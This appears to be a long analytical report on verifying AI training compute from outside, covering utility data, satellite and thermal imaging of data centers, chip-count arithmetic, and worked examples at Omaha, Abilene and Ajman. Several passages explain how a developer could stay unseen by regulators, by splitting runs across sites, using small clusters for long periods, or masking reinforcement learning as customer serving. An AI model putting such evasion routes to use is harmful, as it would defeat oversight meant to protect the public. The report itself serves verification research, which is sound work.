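Utilities already measure how much electricity every grid-connected data center uses, because they bill for it. In ERCOT's market, large customers' meters record energy use at least every 15 minutes. These readings are private between the utility and its customer, and the public usually learns of them only if the company publishes its totals or a regulator includes them in an open case.

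The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects annual electricity sales figures from utilities on Form EIA-861 and publishes them by utility, state and broad type of customer. Most data centers fall under "commercial," together with offices, shops and hospitals, so a new campus might show up as a jump in one utility's commercial sales but wouldn't be listed by name.

The EIA publishes more about power plants, including figures for individual plants of at least 1 MW that connect to the grid. Form EIA-860 covers their generators, and Form EIA-923 covers how much electricity they produce and how much fuel they burn. An analyst may therefore be able to find the output of a data center's own power plant in federal statistics, but the electricity the data center buys from a utility is combined into a state total. These surveys don't cover plants with no grid connection.

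Without meter readings from individual sites, national estimates depend on models. A 2024 study for the Energy Department estimated that all American data centers together used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 20 GW. The researchers based this largely on shipments of computing equipment and assumptions about how heavily it is used. They projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028.

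A 2024 European Union regulation requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those used only for defense or civil protection, to report to a European database every year. This threshold is far below the one in Texas. Operators report their installed IT power, floor area, water use, data traffic, total energy consumption and the energy used by their computing equipment.

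The last two figures are especially useful together because they show the overhead, which otherwise has to be estimated. If a site reports using 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, including 700,800 for its computing equipment, its average facility power is 100 MW and its average IT power is 80 MW. But a yearly total doesn't show when the site used the energy. The computing equipment could have drawn 80 MW all year, or 160 MW for six months and nothing for the other six. Only officials can calculate these averages for a particular data center, because the European Commission publishes only totals for each country and the EU.

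## Estimating a data center's capacity from satellite and aerial images

Anyone can buy a satellite image of a particular data center without the operator's consent or knowledge, whereas the public can't look one up in the European Union's database. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and less detailed ones are free.

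An image shows only the outside of a building. To estimate how much computing equipment the building could hold, an analyst has to confirm that it is a data center, identify and count its cooling machines, and convert that count into megawatts. The largest known errors come from misidentifying these machines.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data centers and warehouses are both large, low buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by the equipment outside. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators are narrower boxes without fans, lined up in rows along the walls. A substation is usually an open gray lot full of transformers and metal frames, with power lines leading to it. A warehouse is more likely to have trucks and loading docks along its sides.

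Analysts look for all three kinds of equipment together because each is common elsewhere. A substation beside a data center may serve neighboring sites. In China and the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be inside a building. Some chillers are also indoors, leaving only their cooling towers visible.

Knowing what a company usually builds helps in identifying its data centers from images. When Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there looked like buildings in Indiana that it had already identified as Amazon's.

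The Federation of American Scientists used the first Colossus data center in Memphis to show how an analyst identifies each part of a site. The main hall is recognizable by its size, white roof and central position. The gas turbines have round exhaust stacks and square air inlets, while the backup generators are plain, pale boxes in neat rows. The site has both cooling towers, with a few large fans each, and air-cooled chillers, with many small ones. The local utility had published a marked-up satellite image, which confirmed the locations of two of the three substations. The study's author had also helped Epoch AI label images of Colossus, so the two organizations' descriptions of the site are not independent.

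*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that these features become less distinctive as sites get smaller. A 10 MW data center might occupy 2,000 square meters and have a row of tall cooling towers. The towers would be unusual for such a small building, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have one. At 1 MW, the site would probably use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center could fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

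Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show exactly where recognition fails, but the result is what one would expect from the cooling equipment.

### How sharp the image has to be

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same place every five days and provide free images with 10-meter pixels, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026). A building of 100,000 square meters covers about 1,000 of these pixels. An analyst can follow the building's outline as it grows but can't see the machines next to it.

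| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, building outline, roof | Bare ground, then a large rectangle | 10 m | Any big construction project |
| Main hall | Large, flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouse |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and metal frames | 50 cm | Substation for a neighboring site |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 cm | Storage containers |
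| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Large generators |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | 30 cm or less | Other rooftop equipment |

Fan size explains the difference between the last two rows. A cooling tower's fan can be 5.5 meters across, or 11 pixels in a 50 cm image. A chiller's fan is typically a little under a meter across, so it spans about two pixels in the same image and three in a 30 cm image.

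Airplanes and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, with pixels a few centimeters wide, and can photograph a building from the side. The count of 35 turbines in Memphis came from images taken from an airplane. But a government can keep aircraft out of its airspace, while satellites need no permission to pass over a country.

Images show construction better than operation. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages an analyst can follow: clearing the site, laying out the hall, pouring foundations, putting up the steel frame, adding the roof and outer walls, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment. The final stage, testing and starting up, changes little on the outside. Before the roof goes on, markings on the foundation may show where the rows of racks will stand.

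Once the roof is complete, an analyst can roughly guess when the computers will start. Epoch AI estimated that two Google buildings in Omaha opened six and eight months after their roofs were finished. It also checked whether the cooling towers and other equipment looked complete.

### Ajman, where the images contradicted the company

Khazna Data Centers, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with images of the site.

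The first announcement was accurate. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground. A sharper image from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part. The steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but the most natural reading of the announcement was wrong by at least four months.

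Khazna also changed its schedule. In October 2024 it expected the data center to operate by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026. The Federation finds the later date much more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to startup. An overseer who relied on the first announcement would have expected a working data center more than a year too early.

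The Ajman images let analysts check the schedule but not the planned capacity of 100 MW. To check capacity, analysts need to see the cooling equipment, which workers install near the end of construction.

### From fans to megawatts

A building can't run more computers than its cooling equipment can keep cool. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for statistical relationships between their cooling capacity and features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans and the unit's floor area. It uses separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers.

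The analyst identifies the type of cooling, estimates the capacity of one unit and counts the units. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The **cooling overhead** accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI reasons that total cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be between 1 and the peak PUE.

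Google's data center in Omaha provides an example. A satellite image of one building shows 7 cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. From these features Epoch AI's model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1 and Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for Google:

- capacity per tower: 210.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 30 MW
- IT power: 210.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW
- facility power: 191 × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW

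The cooling estimate is within 1 percent of the 212 MW calculated earlier from the permit's flow rate of 144,480 gallons per minute. This agreement is good evidence that an analyst can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from its fans.

But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, so the match doesn't show that the building contains 191 MW of computers. Someone who had only the image and the formula would estimate more than twice as much IT power as Epoch AI does. For 210.5 MW of cooling to correspond to 79 MW of IT power, the cooling overhead would have to be about 2.7, far above the range the formula allows. The page does not explain the gap, but Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips.

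### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had a less direct reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of that value.

These results probably overstate how accurate the model would be at a new site. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, and some of the reference values are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's overall error margin is a fairer guide, with about four in five estimates expected to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

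Product specifications suggest the error could be larger. The same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs it, including the fan speed, which an ordinary image doesn't show. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice when it has identified the equipment correctly.

Measuring the fans adds a smaller error. In an image with 30 cm pixels, an error of one pixel is enough to mistake a 5.5-meter fan for a 5.8-meter one. If cooling capacity is proportional to fan area, that mistake raises the estimate by about 11 percent.

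Epoch AI's cooling estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range. The estimates are enough to identify Colossus as a very large data center, but too imprecise to determine whether it is twice as large as another one.

Misidentifying a data center's cooling equipment can make a capacity estimate far too high. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the whole operating site. With a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 443 MW of facility power, less than a third of the original estimate for one building.

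The mistake was so large because cooling towers evaporate water, which removes much more heat than blowing air over a dry surface. One of the Omaha towers can remove about 30 MW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the capacity of a typical air-cooled chiller at a few hundred tons of refrigeration, or roughly 1 to 2 MW. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for Fairwater and relies on satellite images, filings, company statements and information about chips.

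**Amazon's standard data centers** have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. One can contain tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. An analyst who has seen a few of the buildings can easily recognize others, as in Madison County, but has to estimate their capacity from other evidence. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies fit more power into each rack.

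Analysts caught the Fairwater error because 1.5 GW was implausible. A misidentification that made a site look 50 percent too large would be much harder to notice, so Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence when it can.

### Checking one estimate against another at Abilene

Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the power capacity of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some reported power directly, and for others Epoch AI calculated it from chips and cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW because it found that figure the most trustworthy and consistent with the rest.

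A count of chips gives nearly the same answer. Each building holds about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs with a maximum power of 1.2 kW each. Using Epoch AI's figures for the rest of the servers and the other IT equipment:

- GPUs: 50,000 × 1.2 kW = 60 MW
- IT power: 60 × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 105 MW
- facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 105 × 1.4 ≈ 147 MW

Epoch AI trusts chip counts more than cooling estimates, but companies' descriptions of their chips are often ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 contains two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000, though in Epoch AI's experience it usually means 50,000. Assuming 100,000 GPUs would double the estimated power to about 293 MW per building, well above all six estimates, so the cooling equipment can help an analyst decide what a company meant.

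In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW per building. The site's developer, Crusoe, had earlier reported the same IT power per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The match supports the estimate, although Oracle and Crusoe are business partners and may have used the same design figure.

Images also helped Epoch AI estimate when each building began operating:

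| Date | What the images showed | Buildings counted as operating | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 complete, cars parked neatly; trucks and construction equipment at Building 2 | 1 | 103 MW |
| January 15, 2026 | Building 2 as finished as Building 1; most chillers in place at Building 4 | 2 | 206 MW |
| March 24, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 apparently complete, but with fewer cars | 2 | 206 MW |
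| July 28, 2026 | Buildings 5 to 8 roofed, with work continuing | 4 | 412 MW |

A building can look finished in images before it is operating. On April 22, a month after Buildings 3 and 4 in Abilene looked complete, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational there, about the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI therefore waited until late May to count Buildings 3 and 4 as operational. It counted Buildings 5 and 6 in September because Oracle said it had delivered them.

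The last two buildings account for a quarter of the 824 MW now listed for Abilene, and Epoch AI estimated their start dates by extrapolation. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 took seven more months to start, so it added seven months to March and got early November. But its own timeline puts Building 3's start in late May, eight months after September, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to late November. A month's difference could matter to a verifier who needs to know whether a site was running when a company trained a particular model.

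### What heat shows about whether a site is running

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation, which warmer surfaces emit more strongly. A building may look finished for months before anyone turns on its computers, but its cooling equipment warms up when they start. Epoch AI uses thermal video from drones as one way to judge whether a site is operating and to identify its equipment. In the Memphis and Southaven disputes, thermal images helped show which gas turbines were running.

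Two companies that sell this kind of monitoring make stronger claims. SynMax, an energy data company, flew a thermal drone over Abilene while Buildings 3 and 4 were under construction. It reported in its *Vulcan Weekly Research* that all the heat exchangers on the first two buildings were warm and called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads."

Warm heat exchangers show that something inside the building is producing heat, but the source could be an AI model, another program or a test of the cooling system. SynMax expected the first heat from Buildings 3 and 4 to come from testing.

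SynMax and Epoch AI also disagree about when Building 2 started operating. SynMax gives July 31, 2025 for both of the first two buildings, but it took that date from another data company, not from its thermal images. Epoch AI estimates December 24 for Building 2, partly because construction equipment was still there in late September. They may be describing different events, since a company can turn on the first racks months before it installs the rest.

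SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images. Its marketing article *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) claims that the company's 3.5-meter images can reveal when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before a public announcement. At that resolution, an analyst might see that a row of chillers was warm but probably couldn't distinguish individual fans.

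SatVu's article uses a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, as its example. The image shows that a thermal satellite can pick out active equipment, but a bitcoin mine and an AI data center can give off heat in similar ways. The image was also old; SatVu probably took it in 2023, before its HotSat-1 satellite failed that December, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The replacement, HotSat-2, did not launch until March 30, 2026, so SatVu apparently had no working satellite of its own when it advertised round-the-clock monitoring.

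Independent work supports the more modest conclusion that satellites can detect a data center's heat. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that the Antel data center in Pando, Uruguay, creates a "heat island," an area warmer than its surroundings. Researchers who studied more than 8,400 data centers found that the land warmed by an average of 2°C in the months after operations began, according to a press report quoted by the Hacker News commenter WarOnPrivacy. New roofs and pavement can also warm the ground, so the computers may not account for all of this warming.

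Neither result confirms SatVu's claim that a satellite can determine the week a particular site started. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat signatures to be visible at HotSat-2's resolution but leaves studying them to future research.

Ordinary images can also sometimes hint that a data center is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes colored marks on a few fans at a building in Alabama. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, which leaves colored fringes around moving objects, so the fans were probably turning. Epoch AI still listed the site at 0 MW because a few moving fans could mean that workers were only testing them.

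### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, their reasons were that it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center contains, what type they are or how much electricity they use.

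The Federation replies that outsiders can still use images to check a company's construction claims, confirm that visible equipment exists and roughly estimate capacity. Ajman supports the first point and Colossus the other two. But the Federation agrees that ordinary satellite images can't show GPUs, and says they are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or following their daily operation.

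The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how useful a rough estimate is. Epoch AI's work since 2024 suggests that analysts can estimate the power capacity of a large, known site better than Heim and Pilz's objection implies, especially when they also have permits or company statements. But a capacity estimate doesn't show how much power the site is using. A thermal image can suggest that the equipment is on, but even SatVu doesn't claim that its images can measure power use in megawatts.

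Heim and Pilz's point about chips has held up better, since Epoch AI still has to infer the chips at most sites from their owners' purchases. Suppose that an analyst estimates a site's IT power at 100 MW, with an error of up to a factor of 1.4 either way. The four large sites ranked earlier have between 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so:

- low estimate: (100 ÷ 1.4) × 790 ≈ 56,000 H100-equivalents
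- high estimate: (100 × 1.4) × 1,240 ≈ 174,000 H100-equivalents

The high estimate is about three times the low one, even assuming that the building contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity went to non-AI computing. They think cooling equipment might reveal which sites house AI chips, since some of the newest chips need liquid cooling. But other powerful chips can use air cooling, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise the difference fairly easily. Reliable records of the owner's chip purchases would narrow the range more than sharper images would.

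## Why capacity does not reveal the training run

An outsider who had a data center's chip purchase records would know almost exactly how much computing the site can do, but not how much of it went into any one model.

### From megawatts to operations

Three formulas lead from a site's power to a model's training compute:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

capacity = number of chips × peak rate per chip

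training compute = chips used × peak rate per chip × utilization × duration

The IT power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by server and network equipment. The peak rate is the most operations per second the chip can perform. **Utilization** is the fraction of that rate the chips achieve during the run. It never reaches 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

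Dividing capacity by 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second gives H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that Nvidia usually advertises twice the useful rate in its data sheets because it assumes "sparsity," a shortcut that most work can't use. An analyst who copies the advertised figure will double the estimate of a run's operations.

The first two formulas depend on the type of chip. The table uses chip specifications from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) to show what 100 MW of IT power could support. The last column assumes 40 percent utilization.

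| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 69,000 | 69,000 | 21 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 115,000 | 75,000 | 19 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 121,000 | 12 |

Google's Omaha site shows the same effect within one campus. All three operating buildings have the same estimated IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that the first, opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, opened in mid-2026, has about 111,000. The third has more because Google had better chips by then.

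Outsiders can estimate the number of chips and their peak rate, with the errors described earlier. They can't see how many of the chips worked on a particular model, for how long, or at what utilization.

### A worked example in Omaha

The whole Omaha site has about 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, for a peak rate of 3.93 × 10^20 operations per second. If all the chips worked on one model at 40 percent utilization:

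- working rate: 3.93 × 10^20 × 0.4 ≈ 1.57 × 10^20 operations per second
- time to reach 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (1.57 × 10^20) ≈ 636,000 seconds, or 7.4 days

The site would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in less than 18 hours.

A developer that was willing to take 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, could do the same 10^26 operations with far fewer chips:

- peak rate needed: 10^26 ÷ (8,640,000 × 0.4) ≈ 2.89 × 10^19 operations per second
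- H100-equivalents: 2.89 × 10^19 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 14,600
- IT power, at Omaha's average of 840 H100-equivalents per MW: 14,600 ÷ 840 ≈ 17 MW

This is about 7 percent of the site. The other 93 percent could answer customers' requests for the whole 100 days.

A large site doesn't prove that anyone has done a large training run. Over 100 days, the biggest run at Omaha could be anything from zero to about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. If Epoch AI's power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, reaching 10^26 operations could take between 5 and 10 days instead of 7.4. That error matters far less than not knowing whether the chips are training anything.

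A run above the threshold also does not need a very large site. With a peak PUE of 1.4, 17 MW of IT power means 24 MW of facility power, about a third of the level at which the Texas rules for large electricity users begin. A developer that could wait a year would need only 4,000 H100-equivalents and less than 5 MW. Most companies would not wait that long, because their competitors would overtake them, but someone evading a law might. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for almost 900 of the 100-day runs at once.

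*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for how known ones are used. It lists satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, such as devices attached to the chips and interviews with staff.

### Training, experiments and customers

The building doesn't show how a developer divides its chips among training, experiments and inference, but its spending can give a rough idea. Epoch AI thinks that most of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025 went to research and training. That covers the whole company over a year, so it can't be applied to any one site.

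Companies could themselves publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and a label such as research, monitoring or inference for customers. In their hypothetical example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66 to 20 percent, a change that satellite images would not show.

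Dean and Larsen concede that a company under pressure could cheat their basic system. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 percent. But 6 percent of Omaha's capacity is about 12,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in about four months.

### Tenants and their shares

Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceXAI and CoreWeave in 2026. Each tenant's share of a site is often secret, and sometimes even the tenant's identity is uncertain. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

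A small share of a very large site is enough for a large training run. A tenant with 2 percent of Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 operations in about 66 days at 40 percent utilization.

Even a company's total capacity is hard to work out. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 mainly from a memo that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or the two companies may have counted differently.

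Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total compute at more than a million H100-equivalents and checked the estimate against individual data centers. It attributed about 470,000 to the New Carlisle campus in Indiana and about 200,000 to an Amazon site in Mississippi, though it was less sure that Anthropic was the only user of the Mississippi site. The remainder was in chips rented elsewhere. The buildings were useful for checking the total, but Epoch could not have derived the total from them.

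An overseer who tracked only the best-known developers would also miss a lot of chips. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### One run at several sites

Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers.

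Splitting a run this way is difficult because the parts must exchange so much data. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different pieces of the data, then combine their proposed changes to the model before starting the next step. If a model has 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, one set of changes at 2 bytes per parameter is a terabyte, which takes 8 seconds to send over a terabit-per-second link. If each step otherwise takes 10 seconds, sending the changes after every step could make the run 80 percent longer.

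Researchers have found ways for chips to communicate less often during training. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging changes with the others. In tests on small language models, DiLoCo worked about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the imaginary case, exchanging changes every 500 steps would add less than 0.2 percent to the run. It is less clear how well such methods work for the largest models, because companies publish little about how they train them.

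A training run is harder to recognize from any one building when it is split among several sites. A developer could divide the 100-day run among four sites, each using a little over 4 MW of IT power and doing 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The developer would still be covered, because California's threshold applies to the model. But an inspector who knew everything about one site would count only a quarter of the threshold there, and would have to learn about the other three to get the total.

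### Number formats

If Google trained with 16-bit numbers, at half the 8-bit speed, Omaha would need almost 15 days to reach 10^26 operations, and the 100-day run would need about 29,000 H100-equivalents and 35 MW.

The gap is growing on newer chips. Nvidia's Rubin is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, according to Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models on the forum LessWrong, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). An outsider who counted the Rubin chips correctly but guessed the wrong number format could be off by more than a factor of four in their estimate of the number of operations.

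Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, but companies rarely disclose which format they use. Chips can perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, and California's law counts both the same way. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore reach the law's threshold sooner with the same chips, even if the resulting model is no better.

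### Reinforcement learning

Developers train advanced models in at least two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In **reinforcement learning**, it attempts tasks such as writing code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. The model produces its attempts through inference, so a training run can include a lot of inference.

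By a common rule of thumb, producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer trains on every attempt, inference accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, or 25 percent. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, it does 20 operations of inference for every 6 of training, and inference's share rises to 77 percent.

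Inference also tends to have lower utilization, because the chips spend much of their time fetching the model from memory. At 10 percent utilization, Omaha would take 29 days instead of 7.4 to reach 10^26 operations. The developer could also generate the reinforcement learning attempts at many sites, since this requires little communication between them. California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but from outside, generating the attempts could look much like serving customers.

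The second stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. An estimate that covered only pretraining would miss much of what made these models capable.

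### Better algorithms

The same capability also takes less computation over time, as developers find better data, model designs and training methods. Patel and Han tried to measure this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) by training small models with public recipes and text collections from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 developer could match a 2019 result with about one forty-fourth of the computation.

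Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than California's threshold, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training compute grows. He gives the hypothetical example of a model design that saves only about 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so an experiment with public methods can't measure them.

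Lawmakers set compute thresholds because they expect models above them to be unusually capable, but compute becomes a weaker guide to capability as algorithms improve. A fixed number of operations still needs the same hardware, but a developer needs fewer operations to reach a given capability. If its algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can match an older 10^26-operation model using 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which would take about 4,900 H100-equivalents and 6 MW over 100 days.

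### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders rarely learn how good their estimates of training compute are. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The LessWrong user backslashN quotes a passage saying that many of the models used "considerably less," and reports that Anthropic later clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

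Anthropic's capacity pointed to much larger runs. A million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization can perform 10^26 operations in a day and a half.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips and supposed that they had used 16-bit numbers, which halves their speed. A run of 88 days at 40 percent utilization reproduces both figures:

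- earlier guess: 50,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.6 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26
- revised guess: 25,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.6 million seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10^25

The first guess would put the models well above California's threshold, and the second would put them below it. Anthropic's buildings had not changed between the two, and the revised version is still a guess.

The weakest part of such calculations is the share of power they assign to one run, as an estimate for Claude Mythos, a larger model, shows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai*, apparently also Nesov, began with the 1 to 2 GW that each leading company had in late 2025 and supposed that 300 MW of it went to one run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, which could perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations in three months at 40 percent utilization. The chip figures are sound, but the 300 MW is an assumption,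 and with 30 MW the result would be one-tenth as large. Another analysis of the model, *over eight months of progress in two*, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

Kaplan's statement doesn't refute the Mythos estimate, because Kaplan referred to "most" models without specifying which. Nesov thinks Mythos and the related Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

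The disclosure matters for laws with a compute threshold. California's and New York's laws would not apply to a developer whose models all stayed below 10^26, however capable they were. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and that Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more models but would be even harder to check from outside, because a 100-day run of that size in the Omaha example would need fewer than 1,500 H100-equivalents and less than 2 MW.

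### Why compute still matters

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for reinforcement learning, generating training data, and running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company might therefore train its best model with a small fraction of its chips but be unable to design that model without the rest. If so, an estimate of a developer's total compute, such as Epoch AI's figure of a million H100-equivalents for Anthropic, may be a better guide to its prospects than the size of its largest training run.

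Davidson's point about scale supports this. If the best methods help only in large runs, a developer with few chips gains less from learning about them than a developer with many.

backslashN drew a more worrying conclusion from the disclosure. Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement on AI, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitored every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If capable models need less compute than its authors thought, smaller unmonitored groups could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter thought that secret projects would be easier than Plan A supposed, so a pause in development could not last as long.

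Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, and the improvements of 2026 made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Doing that in 100 days would require about 29,000 H100-equivalents and 35 MW of IT power. Matching the newer Fable 5.2 would require more.

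## Telling training from other work with a power meter

Training a model to match Fable 5 in 100 days would take tens of megawatts. Chips draw power in a different pattern when they train a model than when they answer customers' requests, so a verifier with a good enough meter on the site's incoming power cable might be able to tell the two apart without access to any of the site's software.

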